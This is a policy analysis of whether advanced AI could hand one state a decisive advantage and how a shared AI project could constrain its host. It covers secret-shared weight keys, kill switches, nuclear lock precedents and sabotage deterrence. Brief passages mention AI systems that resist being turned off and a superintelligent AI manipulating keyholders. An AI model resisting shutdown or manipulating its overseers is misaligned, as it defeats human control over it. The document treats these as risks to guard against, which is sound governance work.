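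By 1950 the United States had about 300 bombs and the Soviet Union had only a handful, so a lack of means explains less of American restraint after that date. But the Soviet army could still have overrun Western Europe. In April 1950 NSC 68, a secret policy paper for Truman, rejected preventive war both because bombing alone would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender and because many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. A country with a decisive advantage would have only the second reason to hold back, and American restraint never depended on that reason alone.

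## Could advanced AI give one party a decisive advantage?

America's monopoly on the atomic bomb probably never gave it a decisive advantage, but some forecasters think AI could give its first owner one. If they are wrong, the threats and incentives that work between states today would still work on the host of a joint AI project.

### From automated research to military power

The argument for a decisive advantage starts with AI that does AI research. Human researchers are scarce and take decades to train, whereas a company can copy a trained AI system onto as many computers as it has. If the copies build a better system, copies of that system can build the next one sooner. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest that this could fit a decade of AI progress into a year.

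The best-known account of what might follow is *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay in *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He imagines billions of AI scientists and engineers working on weapons, so that a century of military progress takes less than ten years. He uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had ample time to dig in. The American-led coalition had no great advantage in numbers, but he puts its technology 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive, and that months might be enough if progress is very fast.

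He expects the advantage to extend to industry and nuclear weapons. Robots that build robots might raise economic growth to tens of percent a year. Better sensors might detect the quietest submarines, tiny drones might sabotage missiles in their silos, and factories might make thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

The Gulf War supports only part of this. The coalition's lead was in aircraft, sensors and munitions that it had spent decades building, not just in designs for them. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition left the Iraqi government in power. When the United States overthrew that government in 2003, it took Baghdad in three weeks and then fought an insurgency for years. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) treats turning an AI lead into a decisive advantage as a separate challenge for an American national project, along with keeping the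 lead, avoiding war and keeping control of the AI.

### What a lead in time is worth

If AI capability grows 8-fold every year, it doubles every four months, so a project that is four months ahead is twice as capable as its rival. If capability grows 1,000-fold a year, the same lead makes the project 10 times as capable. In general, a project with a lead of *m* months is more capable by a factor of *g* to the power *m*/12, where *g* is the annual growth factor.

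| Growth per year | One-week lead | Four-month lead | One-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-fold | 1.04 | 2 | 8 |
| 1,000-fold | 1.14 | 10 | 1,000 |

Capability means something like effective computing power, the amount of computing that older methods would need to match a system's performance. Nobody knows how much military strength a given increase in capability would bring. OpenAI's GPT-4 took perhaps 70 times as much computing to train as GPT-3, which gave OpenAI a commercial lead but no military one. A similar increase might matter much more if it were the difference between AI that helps weapons designers and AI that can replace them.

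The value of a lead also depends on how long fast progress lasts. If both projects eventually reach the same limit, the follower gets there four months after the leader and the gap closes. The leader has only those four months to do something irreversible, such as disarming its rivals.

The size of the lead also depends on whether the fast progress stays inside one project. Suppose the leader starts ahead by a factor of 2 and grows 1,000-fold over the next year, while its rival keeps growing 8-fold a year. The lead grows to a factor of 2 × 1,000/8, or 250. If the rival then steals the model weights, it gets the same AI at once, though it may have fewer computers to run it on. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that American laboratories were so insecure that China could probably steal what it needed. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects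 theft to become much harder once AI does the research, because no human employees would know the secrets and spies would have nobody to recruit.

### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Automated research does not guarantee an intelligence explosion, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Economists measure the returns to research with *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Once AI does the research, doubling software efficiency also doubles the research effort that the same computers can supply. Each doubling of efficiency then takes less time than the one before if *r* is above 1, and more time if *r* is below 1.

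In a simple version of the model, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the previous one. Suppose AI does all the research and the first doubling takes six months. With *r* = 2, the next three take about 4.2, 3 and 2.1 months, and progress would become infinitely fast within 21 months if nothing stopped it. With *r* = 0.5, the next three take 12, 24 and 48 months, so there is no explosion.

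In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) argues that predictions of runaway self-improvement rest on implausible assumptions about growth. A common piece of evidence for doubt is Nicholas Bloom and colleagues' finding that keeping chip density doubling about every two years took roughly 18 times as much research effort by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Ideas had clearly become harder to find, but that can slow a feedback loop without stopping it. Density doubled about 21 times over that period while research effort doubled only about four times, so each doubling of effort brought about five doublings of density (*r* was around 5).

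Researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that measures AI progress, estimated *r* for several kinds of software in 2024 and got some values above 1 and some below. The estimates cover a period when researchers also had more computers to experiment on each year. An AI project that suddenly gained a million automated researchers would still have the same number of chips. If progress depends mostly on large experiments, the extra researchers would spend much of their time waiting for chips to run them on.

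Evidence from inside AI companies is hard to interpret, because AI could write most of a company's code and still make its research only slightly faster. If coding takes a quarter of researchers' time and AI removes 80% of that work, AI saves 20% of the total time and research goes 1.25 times as fast. To make research ten times as fast, AI would have to remove 90% of the total time, including the time spent choosing experiments, waiting for them and checking the results.

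People are also poor judges of their own speed. In early 2025 METR, which tests AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them 20% faster. AI has improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about today's systems, but the programmers' misjudgment is still a reason to want outside measurements.

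### How far ahead the leaders are

One way to estimate the leaders' advantage is by how long it takes until anyone can download a model as good as theirs. In October 2025, Epoch estimated that open models, whose weights are public, were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to eight months. At 8-fold growth a year, these lags amount to a lead of about 1.7 to 4 times, which would be modest by the standards of the Gulf War.

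Such figures could underestimate the lead of a project that wanted to keep its advantage. They compare released models, and a developer may have better ones that it uses only internally. Open models also catch up partly by learning from the outputs of closed ones, and a project could withhold those outputs. However, once a state has downloaded an open model, the host of a joint project could not take it back.

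### Outgrowing everyone else

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes a route to dominance that begins with economic growth rather than an attack. Countries that all grow at the same constant rate keep their relative sizes. But if growth keeps accelerating, the country that started first pulls further ahead, even if the others follow the same growth path later.

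The effect is easiest to see with a made-up growth curve. Suppose a country's output doubles each time the time left before a certain date halves, and its rival follows the same curve a year later.

| Time the leader has left | Leader's output (start = 1) | Leader's output relative to rival's |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1 | 1.1 |
| 1 year | 10 | 2 |
| 5 weeks | 100 | 11 |
| 4 days | 1,000 | 101 |

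In the example, the rival is always exactly one year behind. That one-year lead becomes a hundredfold advantage only after the leader's economy has grown a thousandfold. No real economy could follow this growth curve to the end, and how far the leader gets depends on when land, energy or materials slow it down.

Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could produce more than 99% of world output, but only if it tried hard to. Selling its AI and robots abroad would presumably help other countries grow, while keeping them at home would give those countries a reason to act early. The LessWrong commenter thinks that even a small nation could outgrow the world if it had a long enough head start and nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. The host of a joint project that depends on its partners for chips could not count on avoiding attack or embargo.

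### Fearon on nuclear deterrence

Fearon, in a chapter of the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, accepts that AI might produce enormous growth and much better weapons, but denies that either would let a state conquer a nuclear-armed one. Before nuclear weapons, a country had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities, whereas a state with a second-strike force can destroy them even while losing the war.

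Fearon's example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy, less than half the population of South Korea, and 7% of the population of the United States. In 1930 such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power. Today the United States has thousands more nuclear warheads than North Korea but has been unable to make the Kim government give up its arsenal. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares conflict between nuclear states to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may win.

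AI would therefore have to enable either a first strike that destroys all of a rival's weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. The strike would require thousands of sensors, missiles and people to perform correctly at the same moment, in an operation that nobody can fully test beforehand. Suppose a country has 100 nuclear weapons on submarines and trucks, and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each before it can be fired. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only a 37% chance of destroying them all. To raise that to 90%, it would need a 99.9% chance of destroying each one.

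The weaker state can also make its weapons harder to target by adding decoys, keeping bombers in the air, or moving submarines into a large lake that hostile ships cannot enter. It can disconnect its launch systems from outside networks and send orders using random codes printed on paper. If the attacker's missile defences improve, the weaker state can deliver bombs some other way. Russia's worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can cross an ocean. A desperate government might smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities in advance. Fearon points out that governments have failed to stop drug smuggling despite great efforts.

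Fearon also objects to arguments that assume superintelligence could have any power physics allows, because no policy could protect anyone against that. He adds that racing to get such a power first would make little sense, because no system of accountability would be secure enough for people to trust their own government with it. If that assumption holds, he agrees with the pessimists about binding rules.

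### Where the nuclear argument is weaker

Countermeasures take time. In 2002 the United States left the treaty that limited missile defences, and President Putin announced Poseidon only in 2018. If an intelligence explosion took a year, a state that waited to see the threat would probably respond too late. Fearon replies that the attacker also needs time, because a brilliant drone design is useless until somebody builds factories, trains units and settles thousands of small disputes about how to use it. In another chapter of the collection, Karl Mueller likewise expects AGI to take more than a few years to spread through armies and economies after it arrives. Aschenbrenner's robots might shorten this delay, but people would have to build the first robot factories.

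An attacker could also combine the two methods Fearon considers, and two imperfect systems together can threaten a second-strike force that either alone would leave intact. In the example above, a defence that stops 95% of the surviving missiles would raise the chance that no missile gets through from 37% to about 95%. Even so, few leaders would accept a one-in-twenty chance of losing one or more cities, especially since a smuggled bomb would avoid both the first strike and the defence.

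Nuclear weapons are also much better at preventing conquest than at preventing other losses. If the host locked its partners out of the data centres without invading anyone, a nuclear-armed partner would have to threaten a suicidal war over votes and profits, and the host might well doubt that threat. A leader that outgrew the rest of the world could leave every nuclear state in North Korea's position, safe from invasion but with little influence over anything else. Such a leader would not have a decisive advantage as defined here, but it might still gain more from seizing the project than from sharing it. By the break-even test, that makes an attempt worthwhile when the host is confident of success.

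### Limits on what intelligence can do

Some obstacles would remain however intelligent an AI became. *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025), by Edward Geist and Alvin Moon of the RAND Corporation, sets out limits from physics and the theory of computation. If a submarine captain chooses a patrol area by rolling dice in a closed cabin, even a superintelligent AI can't predict the choice without information from inside the cabin.

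Geist had earlier applied the theory of computation to finding nuclear forces. An attacker must combine reports from many sensors and work out which refer to the same object. If two scans each show ten objects, there are about 3.6 million ways to pair them up. With twenty objects, there are more than two quintillion. Computer scientists know shortcuts for matching two scans, but no method that is always fast for three or more. A defender can add decoys to make the problem grow much faster than the attacker's computing power.

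In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern replies that arguments of this kind prove much less than they seem to, because they usually concern exact solutions to the worst cases, and a small advantage in skill can produce a large advantage in results. Chess generalized to boards of any size is intractable in the same sense, yet an inexpensive program beats every human player. An attacker likewise needs only a good enough guess about where the submarines are. The accuracy required depends on how much damage the attacker will accept, so Geist's argument is more persuasive against the possibility of a perfect first strike than against that of a merely promising one.

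Secret messages may be easier to protect. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater describe two people defending their messages against an increasingly capable AI. The pair's last resort is a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message and used only once. Every possible message of that length is then equally consistent with the coded text, so greater capability doesn't help the AI decode it. The AI could still try to persuade or deceive someone who has the key. Vermeer and Heitzenrater suggest requiring several people to approve important actions, which would make such manipulation more difficult and easier to detect. They present their confidence in these safeguards as a hypothesis for engineers to test.

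### Threats besides conquest

A disarming strike is only one of the dangers that worry defence planners. In Senate testimony based on a paper with Joel Predd, Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, listed these:

- **Wonder weapons:** the first state to get AGI might suddenly acquire a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack that leaves its victim unable to hit back in kind.
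- **Systemic shifts:** AGI might change what makes states powerful, for instance by favouring those that hide over those that search.
- **Empowered nonexperts:** it might guide amateurs through building dangerous weapons.
- **Artificial entities:** AI systems might act independently and resist efforts to turn them off.
- **Instability:** the race to build AGI might cause a war before anyone has it.

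Only the first two would give a state a lasting advantage. Mitre notes that in past military innovations, adopting a technology well has mattered more than inventing it. A member that could put AI into its factories and armed forces quickly might therefore gain more from a joint project than the host, even without the largest data centre.

Fearon thinks wonder weapons and systemic shifts are too unlikely to justify an intense arms race or preemptive attacks. He worries more about amateurs with biological weapons and about propaganda that makes people distrust one another. If he is right, AI might spread the power to destroy more widely without giving anyone the power to rule. Members would then want rules against leaks as well as seizure, and giving several countries copies of the model weights could make leaks more likely. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that act for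 themselves. If such a system gained the advantage, a treaty among states would not bind it.

### One rival or all of them

A party can be ahead of each of its rivals and still be far behind all of them combined. The United States has the world's largest economy at market exchange rates, but it produces only about a quarter of the world's output. Relative to the rest of the world's output, its own would have to triple to match it and grow about 300-fold to make up 99% of the total.

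The same is true of nuclear weapons. Eight states besides the United States have them. If the United States had a 90% chance of disarming each one, and the chances were independent, it would have only a 43% chance of disarming all eight. It would also have to strike them at almost the same time, since an attack on one would warn the rest.

AI research does not add up this simply. Eight countries that each have last year's model cannot match this year's by running their models together. They can pool their chips to train a better one, but that takes time, and they may not trust one another enough to do it. A coalition's combined strength therefore helps more in a contest of factories and armies than in one that a single discovery might decide within weeks.

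Within a joint project, the relevant coalition may be even smaller. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have no nuclear weapons and rely on American ones for protection, which would not help them if the United States hosted the project and broke the treaty. Russia and China have their own second-strike forces, but they would be very unlikely to risk their cities to restore Japan's votes in a project that had excluded them.

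## Would splitting physical control among members hold them to the rules?

If the host took over a joint project, Japan or the Netherlands could not regain its place by force, so it would need some control over the machines beforehand. Forethought's design for an international project, which William MacAskill calls "Intelsat for AGI", is meant to provide that control. It has nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

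Half of the computers would be outside the United States, in other founders' territory, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to the kill switches. The project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, "if technically feasible", so that unlocking them would require two-thirds of the founders to act together.

### What the votes are worth

Votes would be proportional to equity. The United States would hold 52%, and the other eight founders would hold 15% in total. The project would reserve 10% for countries in good standing, meaning those that have not attacked members or trained large models without permission. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23% in stages. The United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model, releasing its weights or amending the treaty, would require two-thirds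 of the votes, so the United States would seem to need nearly 15% of the total vote from other members.

On this report's reading of the draft treaty, the United States might not need any other member's votes. Companies that buy equity get no votes, and the draft does not specify whether their shares count towards the total. If companies bought the whole 23% and those shares did not count, the United States would hold 52 of 77 votes, just over two-thirds. The same would be true on the first day, before any of the 23% was sold, if unsold shares did not count. The 10% reserved for countries in good standing might also carry no votes, because the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership and some of those countries would not be members.

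| Shares that count as votes | Total | US share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 52% |
| All except the reserved 10% | 90 | 58% |
| All except the 23% on sale | 77 | 67.5% |
| The founders' shares only | 67 | 78% |

In MacAskill's summary of the plan, major decisions also need the agreement of two-thirds of the founders as a safeguard against this, so the United States would need five partners however the shares were counted. The draft treaty omits that requirement. Since amending the treaty is a major decision, a United States with two-thirds of the votes could also rewrite any other protection. The partners should want the treaty to require founder consent, including for amendments.

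The ban on outside projects has a similar gap. Members promise not to train a model using more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations unless the project approves. This approval is not on the list of major decisions, so on a literal reading the United States could use its 52% majority to grant itself permission. It would still have to accept oversight verifying that the new model could not do much to automate AI research, but the same majority might choose the overseers.

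Better drafting could close all of these gaps, but members could still ignore the rules. Encrypting the weights is meant to constrain the host even if it ignores the treaty.

### Sharing a key among nine governments

Suppose eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. They would need 462 ordinary locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) showed how to get the same result by giving each person a single number.

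Three people can share the secret number 5 so that any two of them can recover it. Someone draws a straight line that starts at height 5 and rises by a random amount at each step, say 3. Its height is 8 after one step, 11 after two and 14 after three, and each person receives one of these points. Any two people can draw the line through their points and follow it back to 5. A person with only the first point can't work out the secret, because a line from any starting height could pass through it. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock, so that knowing one point doesn't change how likely each possible secret is.

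If six of nine people must agree, the scheme uses a curve that takes six points to determine instead of a line. Five people who pool their numbers still learn nothing about the secret. In an AI project, the secret would probably be the key to the encrypted weights rather than the weights, since a key is very short. Every founder could then store the encrypted file, which would be useless without the key.

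If unlocking the AI takes six of the nine founders, any four can block it. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence closely, but they would still need at least one of the other four founders, the chip-making countries, to unlock it.

However, six partners could unlock the AI without the United States, which would be paying 52% of the cost and might not accept this. Shamir points out that more important people can hold more shares. If the United States held four shares, each partner held one, and unlocking took nine of the twelve, nobody could unlock the AI without the United States. The United States would still need five partners to unlock it, and any four partners could still block it.

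The partners also have to be able to refuse. Suppose the United States wants the weights for something the treaty forbids, and each of its eight partners independently has a 30% chance of giving in to pressure. The chance that at least five give in is about 6%, rising to 36% if each partner's chance is 50%. Most of the partners rely on American military protection, so they might well give in together. A government could make it harder for itself to give in by splitting its own share again, perhaps between its prime minister and its highest court.

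Governments can lose shares as well as surrender them. Under the six-of-nine rule, the project could recover the key after losing three shares but not after losing four. The members could guard against gradual theft by issuing new shares from time to time without changing the key. A spy who stole three old shares and three new ones could not combine them to recover the key.

The scheme is weakest once the weights are unlocked. In one of Shamir's examples, a company's cheque-signing machine accepts cards from any three executives, rebuilds the signing key, signs the cheque and destroys the key, so every cheque needs the consent of three executives. But an AI system needs its weights for as long as it runs, and a project that had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on one would want to run it all day. Six founders might approve the unlocking for medical research, but they couldn't tell from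 their shares what else the host was using the AI for.

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a way to require members' continuing consent. Each of several countries holds a cryptographic key and regularly sends a signed message to the data centres, which run only while enough messages arrive. In Bostrom's example, no single country can stop the computers, but any two-thirds of the countries can. With nine founders, this would let the United States and three partners keep the AI running against the wishes of the other five. If the computers instead needed six messages to run, any four founders could halt the AI, just as any four could refuse to unlock it.

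### Locks on nuclear weapons

Governments have some experience with locks of this kind. In the 1950s the United States began stationing nuclear weapons in Western Europe, including many that allied forces would deliver in a war. In March 1962 a British minister told Parliament that American detachments kept the warheads in "constant physical custody" (Hansard, 1962). Members of Congress were less sure. The physicist Harold Agnew, who advised them, later recalled a lone American sentry with a rifle guarding fighter-bombers that had German markings and carried nuclear bombs. According to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy wondered whether the United States had legally "lost possession" of the weapons on such aircraft. After inspecting NATO bases, one of its subcommittees recommended electronic devices to improve custody and command.

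A government lawyer's memo in the State Department's *Atomic Stockpiles* (1961) distinguishes custody, meaning that Americans physically guard the weapon, from control, meaning that nobody can use it without authority. A lock provides only control. Allied soldiers could still carry off a locked bomb, but the lawyer thought the lock would probably remove their main reason to do so. That is also the best argument for splitting the key to an AI system, because a host that captured the data centres while the weights were locked would gain many computers but would be unable to use the AI.

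President Kennedy ordered locks for all the nuclear weapons in NATO commands in June 1962. They later became known as permissive action links. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had set out four possible aims in a memo attached to the order, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), from the easiest to the hardest:

- to stop one disturbed person from using a weapon;
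- to satisfy the legal and political requirements of American control;
- to stop American or allied troops from using weapons without authority in a crisis or a battle;
- to make a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that seized it by force.

Wiesner thought existing precautions already went some way towards the easiest aim. He thought the hardest would require engineers to develop weapons that destroyed themselves if anyone tried to get around the lock. Preventing a host from seizing a joint AI project is an aim of the hardest kind.

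The value of a lock also depends on who has the code. Wiesner wrote that any level of command could hold the code, and that in an emergency headquarters could release it to the American officer beside the weapon. Control would then be no tighter than it was before the locks were installed. A joint project would face the same pressure to unlock in an emergency. In a confrontation with China, the host might ask its partners to leave the weights unlocked until the danger passed, and they might find it hard to refuse.

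The two-person rule is even more limited. In an American missile launch centre, two officers must turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to operate both. This protects against an officer who goes mad or changes sides, but not against the president, whom both officers obey. Similarly, a rule requiring any two engineers to approve access to the weights would protect the project from a thief, but not from a host government that gave orders to both engineers.

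Some NATO missiles could be used only if two governments agreed. Britain hosted 60 American-made Thor missiles between 1959 and 1963. Launching one took a British officer's key, and arming its warhead took an American officer's key. The arrangement shows that close allies can accept balanced physical control, in which neither side can use the weapons alone. But Britain's veto covered only those 60 missiles, and the United States had thousands of other nuclear weapons that it could use without British consent.

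The West German and Italian governments of the 1950s asked for less. They accepted American weapons without asking when or how the United States might use them, according to the National Security Archive's *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part I*. NATO's commander was later willing to reach a "consent for use" agreement with Italy, according to a cable from the American ambassador, Reinhardt.

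NATO's locks are therefore better evidence about restraining weak members than strong ones. The strongest ally designed the locks, kept the codes and placed the weapons in other countries. In a joint AI project, the strongest member would be the host, and its partners would be asking it to accept locks it could not open alone. The nuclear precedent is Ukraine, which hosted weapons without having the codes but might eventually have bypassed them. A lock that eventually fails is still useful if the other members can act before it does.

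### What the host could still do

Unlike a bomb, which can stay locked until it is retired, an AI system is worth very little unless someone runs it. Wiesner's self-destroying weapon also has no real equivalent for AI, because a stolen copy of the weights works as well as the original, and destroying one copy is pointless if the host has another.

The host could most easily keep a copy of the weights when the project finished training the AI, or while the AI was running. At those times the weights have to be usable somewhere, and half the computers would be in buildings the host guarded. To guard against this, the project could do the last stage of training in another founder's territory, or station staff from several countries in every building with permanent rights of access. Special chips might keep the weights unreadable even to the people operating them, but the founders would then have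 to trust the chips' designers, and most of the leading designers are American.

The host could also train a replacement, because splitting the key protects the finished file but not the knowledge of how to make another. MacAskill expects the project to hire a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, whose engineers would know the methods and would mostly be subject to American law. Suppose the original training took six months on all of the project's computers. With half of them, the United States could repeat it in a year, or in four months if methods had become three times as efficient in the meantime.

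The partners could do the same with their half if they worked together. A partner working alone would have, on average, only about 6% of the computers and would need eight years with the original methods, or nearly three with the better ones. The atomic planners of 1946 hoped their dispersed plants would deter a seizure. For the partners' computers to deter one, the eight partners would need to have a plan for combining them before the host broke the treaty, and somebody to run the combined effort. They might also need the same engineers.

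The host could also send soldiers to seize the sites. The split key would keep them from using the AI if it was locked, but only the kill switches could stop them if it was already running. The host would control the building, the power supply and the communications lines, so the partners would have to trust that it had not tampered with the switches. Bostrom's signed messages are better suited to a seizure, because the computers are supposed to stop when they lose contact with the partners.

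MacAskill suspects that the United States would not accept kill switches. He offers a milder version, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. If the founders owned chips in proportion to their equity, the other eight could destroy 15 of every 67, or about 22%. The United States would still have the rest, which might be enough to run the AI and train its successor.

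The break-even test shows why the members have to cover every route. In the base case, a seizure is worthwhile when its chance of success is above 70%. Suppose the host has a 60% chance of keeping a usable copy of the weights and, if that fails, a 50% chance of training a replacement in time. Either way, it has a 90% chance of keeping enough working computers. Its overall chance of success is then 72%, just enough to make an attempt worthwhile. If the partners could rule out a replacement, for example by having key engineers work in several countries, the chance would fall to 54%. These numbers are invented, and a real host could not estimate them well, but even excellent protection of the weights achieves much less if the host can build a second system without them.

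Physical safeguards would also be easiest to obtain at the start. MacAskill suggests that the other democracies form a coalition before negotiating with the United States, and he lists threats they could make, including refusing to supply chips or the machines that make them. He thinks these threats might not have to be very credible, because his plan requires so little of the United States. A split key and foreign kill switches would be larger concessions, so I expect they would be among the first things the American negotiators tried to remove.

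### Relying on the host's own law

Bostrom's open global investment model starts from property rights instead. One or more ordinary companies build AGI, and people all over the world buy their shares. In the version closest to a joint project, a single American company leads. Foreign governments may own part of it, perhaps up to 20% each, and the United States promises not to nationalise it, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares. The US government could still regulate the company and block unsafe products.

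Bostrom thinks established property law may bind a government better than a new treaty written for AGI. Courts and officials already know how to apply property law, and many powerful people would lose money if it collapsed. He compares this to a foreign company that builds a mine in an unstable country and takes on prominent local families as partners so that they will defend the investment. Weingast's theory likewise predicts that rules last when the people who could defend them expect to suffer if the rules collapse.

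The model has practical advantages over Intelsat for AGI. Companies already exist, private investors could provide the money, and nine parliaments would not have to ratify a treaty first. Bostrom acknowledges that other countries might see an official collaboration between governments as more legitimate. They might also dislike the United States collecting most of the tax on the company's profits.

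In a discussion of the forum version of *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom calls the model "something of a dual veto structure", because the company and the host government must both favour a step before it goes ahead. In a government project, only the government has to agree. But a company's veto over its own government may be weak. Anthropic, for example, obeyed the government's suspension order in June 2026. Bostrom lists the government's tools for controlling defence companies, which include export restrictions, security clearances and the power to put its own orders first. He also warns that an AGI company would be a more tempting target than an arms manufacturer, because it might have enormous profits, few employees to defend it, and many enemies among people whose jobs it had automated.

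Some readers of the forum version objected that the model would reward the founders and early investors of companies that had put everyone in danger. Bostrom replied that there should be a presumption against confiscating what people earned under the existing rules, and that governments could still tax the largest fortunes more heavily. The objection also bears on whether the rules would hold, because politicians can seize property more easily when the public thinks its owners don't deserve it.

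I think a more serious problem is that American and foreign shareholders have different interests. A government that wanted sole control could take only the foreigners' shares and give some of them to Americans. The wealthy Americans who were supposed to defend the company would then gain from the seizure, like the favoured group in Weingast's game. There is a precedent in the United States, which seized German-owned businesses after entering the First World War and in 1918 sold one of them, the American branch of the drug maker Bayer, to an American company. Property law in the United States survived the seizures very well, but it did not protect the German owners.

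Bostrom suggests supplementing legal protections by keeping some data centres and copies of the weights abroad, where other governments could seize them as a last resort if the United States broke its promises. His signed-message scheme is another optional protection for investors. With these additions, his company would have much the same physical safeguards as MacAskill's project, and the same difficulty getting the host to accept them. Without them, foreign investors would depend on American courts and on officials willing to enforce the courts' rulings against their own government.

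Bostrom intends the model mainly for the period before full superintelligence, when those courts would probably still matter. A government that robbed foreign investors at that stage would also scare off investors it still needed and might lose its supply of chips.

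## Can members enforce the rules by staying able to disable the project?

Running an advanced AI system takes chips, electricity, skilled people and the model weights, and losing any one of them may stop it. Members too weak to take a joint project back from the host might therefore still be able to disable it. If the host expects them to do so, it has much less to gain from seizing the project.

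### From rivals to partners

The best-known version of this idea is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks and colleagues describe in *Superintelligence Strategy* and name by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The rivals would act because the state might lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or might keep control and use the AI against them.

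The summary in Transformer's newsletter *Can we deter a race to superintelligence?* lists possible responses from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres, though Hendrycks and his co-authors think such strikes are probably unnecessary. They think MAIM already describes relations between the AI powers. They hope fear of sabotage will persuade states to develop superintelligence slowly, under joint supervision and with an agreed division of the benefits.

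Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states threaten to destroy the asset before anyone can use it, rather than to punish an attack afterward as in nuclear deterrence. Penalties cannot deter a host that is certain of success, but a credible threat to disable the AI would make the host less certain.

A 2026 proposal for "multi-sovereign" deterrence would have a shared institution make the threat. Member states would gather most of the world's advanced AI computers at a few monitored sites under an international body. The body could punish a member by cutting off its access to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to computing power in general. Harsher penalties would need larger majorities.

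The members would also hold kill switches that they could use without the body's consent. About 30% of the members acting together could shut the computers down, although the author acknowledges that the threshold might have to be higher, perhaps above 50%. As a last resort, any state with the means could attack the sites on its own. The sites would be far from cities so that an attack would kill few people.

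The kill switches resemble those in Forethought's plan, and a host might tamper with them. But a missile launched from another country doesn't depend on anything the host or the institution controls. The proposal's author is unsure whether the overall approach would do more good than harm.

### How reliable the threat must be

In the base case of the break-even test, the host attempts a seizure if its chance of success is above 70%. Suppose its chance would be 90% if the other members did nothing, and that they have a chance *x* of disabling the AI before the host can benefit from it. The host's chance of success is then 0.9 × (1 − *x*), which falls to 70% when *x* is about 22%. In general, to deter the host, *x* must be at least 1 − *q\**/*q*, where *q\** is the break-even chance of success and *q* is the chance of success without interference.

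Sabotage that failed three times out of four could therefore still deter the host in the base case. It would have to succeed more often if the host valued sole control more or had less to lose.

| Case | Break-even chance | Chance of disabling needed |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | 70% | 22% |
| Members offer a larger share | 85% | 6% |
| Sole control is worth twice as much | 47% | 48% |
| Failure costs only the lost share | 40% | 56% |

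Even 22% may be hard to reach, because four conditions must all hold. The members must notice the seizure in time, have some means of stopping the AI, and be willing to use it, and the means must still work against a host that has the AI's help. If these conditions are independent and equally likely, each needs a probability of about 69% for the members to reach 22%. If each probability is 50%, the members will succeed only 6% of the time, and the host's chance of success will still be 84%.

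The calculation also assumes that a host whose AI stops working cannot simply rebuild it.

### Noticing a seizure in time

Critics of MAIM doubt that states would know when to act. Transformer points out that a missile is visible in flight, but no comparable signal shows that a rival's ordinary AI research has become a bid for superintelligence. Barnett and Scher think deterrence requires clear limits that others can monitor, such as a ban on training any model whose skill at cyberattacks exceeds a stated level.

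Partners in a joint project may be unable to tell how dangerous a model is, but they will know if soldiers have locked their engineers out of the building. Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that a joint project would also find it hard to hide a large training run. Its staff would have to tell the members when the run would start, how long it would last, and how much computing power and which data it would use. A leader who wanted to use the AI for a surprise attack would have trouble secretly persuading allies and companies to go along with it.

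But in the project Belfield describes, the members would be much less able to detect a seizure. The computers would be in the United States, American security agencies would guard them, and the US government would probably make the final decisions after consulting its allies. The allies would know much about the project's official work but little about any orders the guards had received. They might also miss a seizure that began with someone quietly copying the model weights.

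Some governments have hidden much larger activities. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people in a weapons programme. Western intelligence agencies badly underestimated the programme until defectors described it. A joint project should be easier to monitor because it would have foreign staff, which the Soviet laboratories did not. That advantage shrinks if AI takes over the staff's work.

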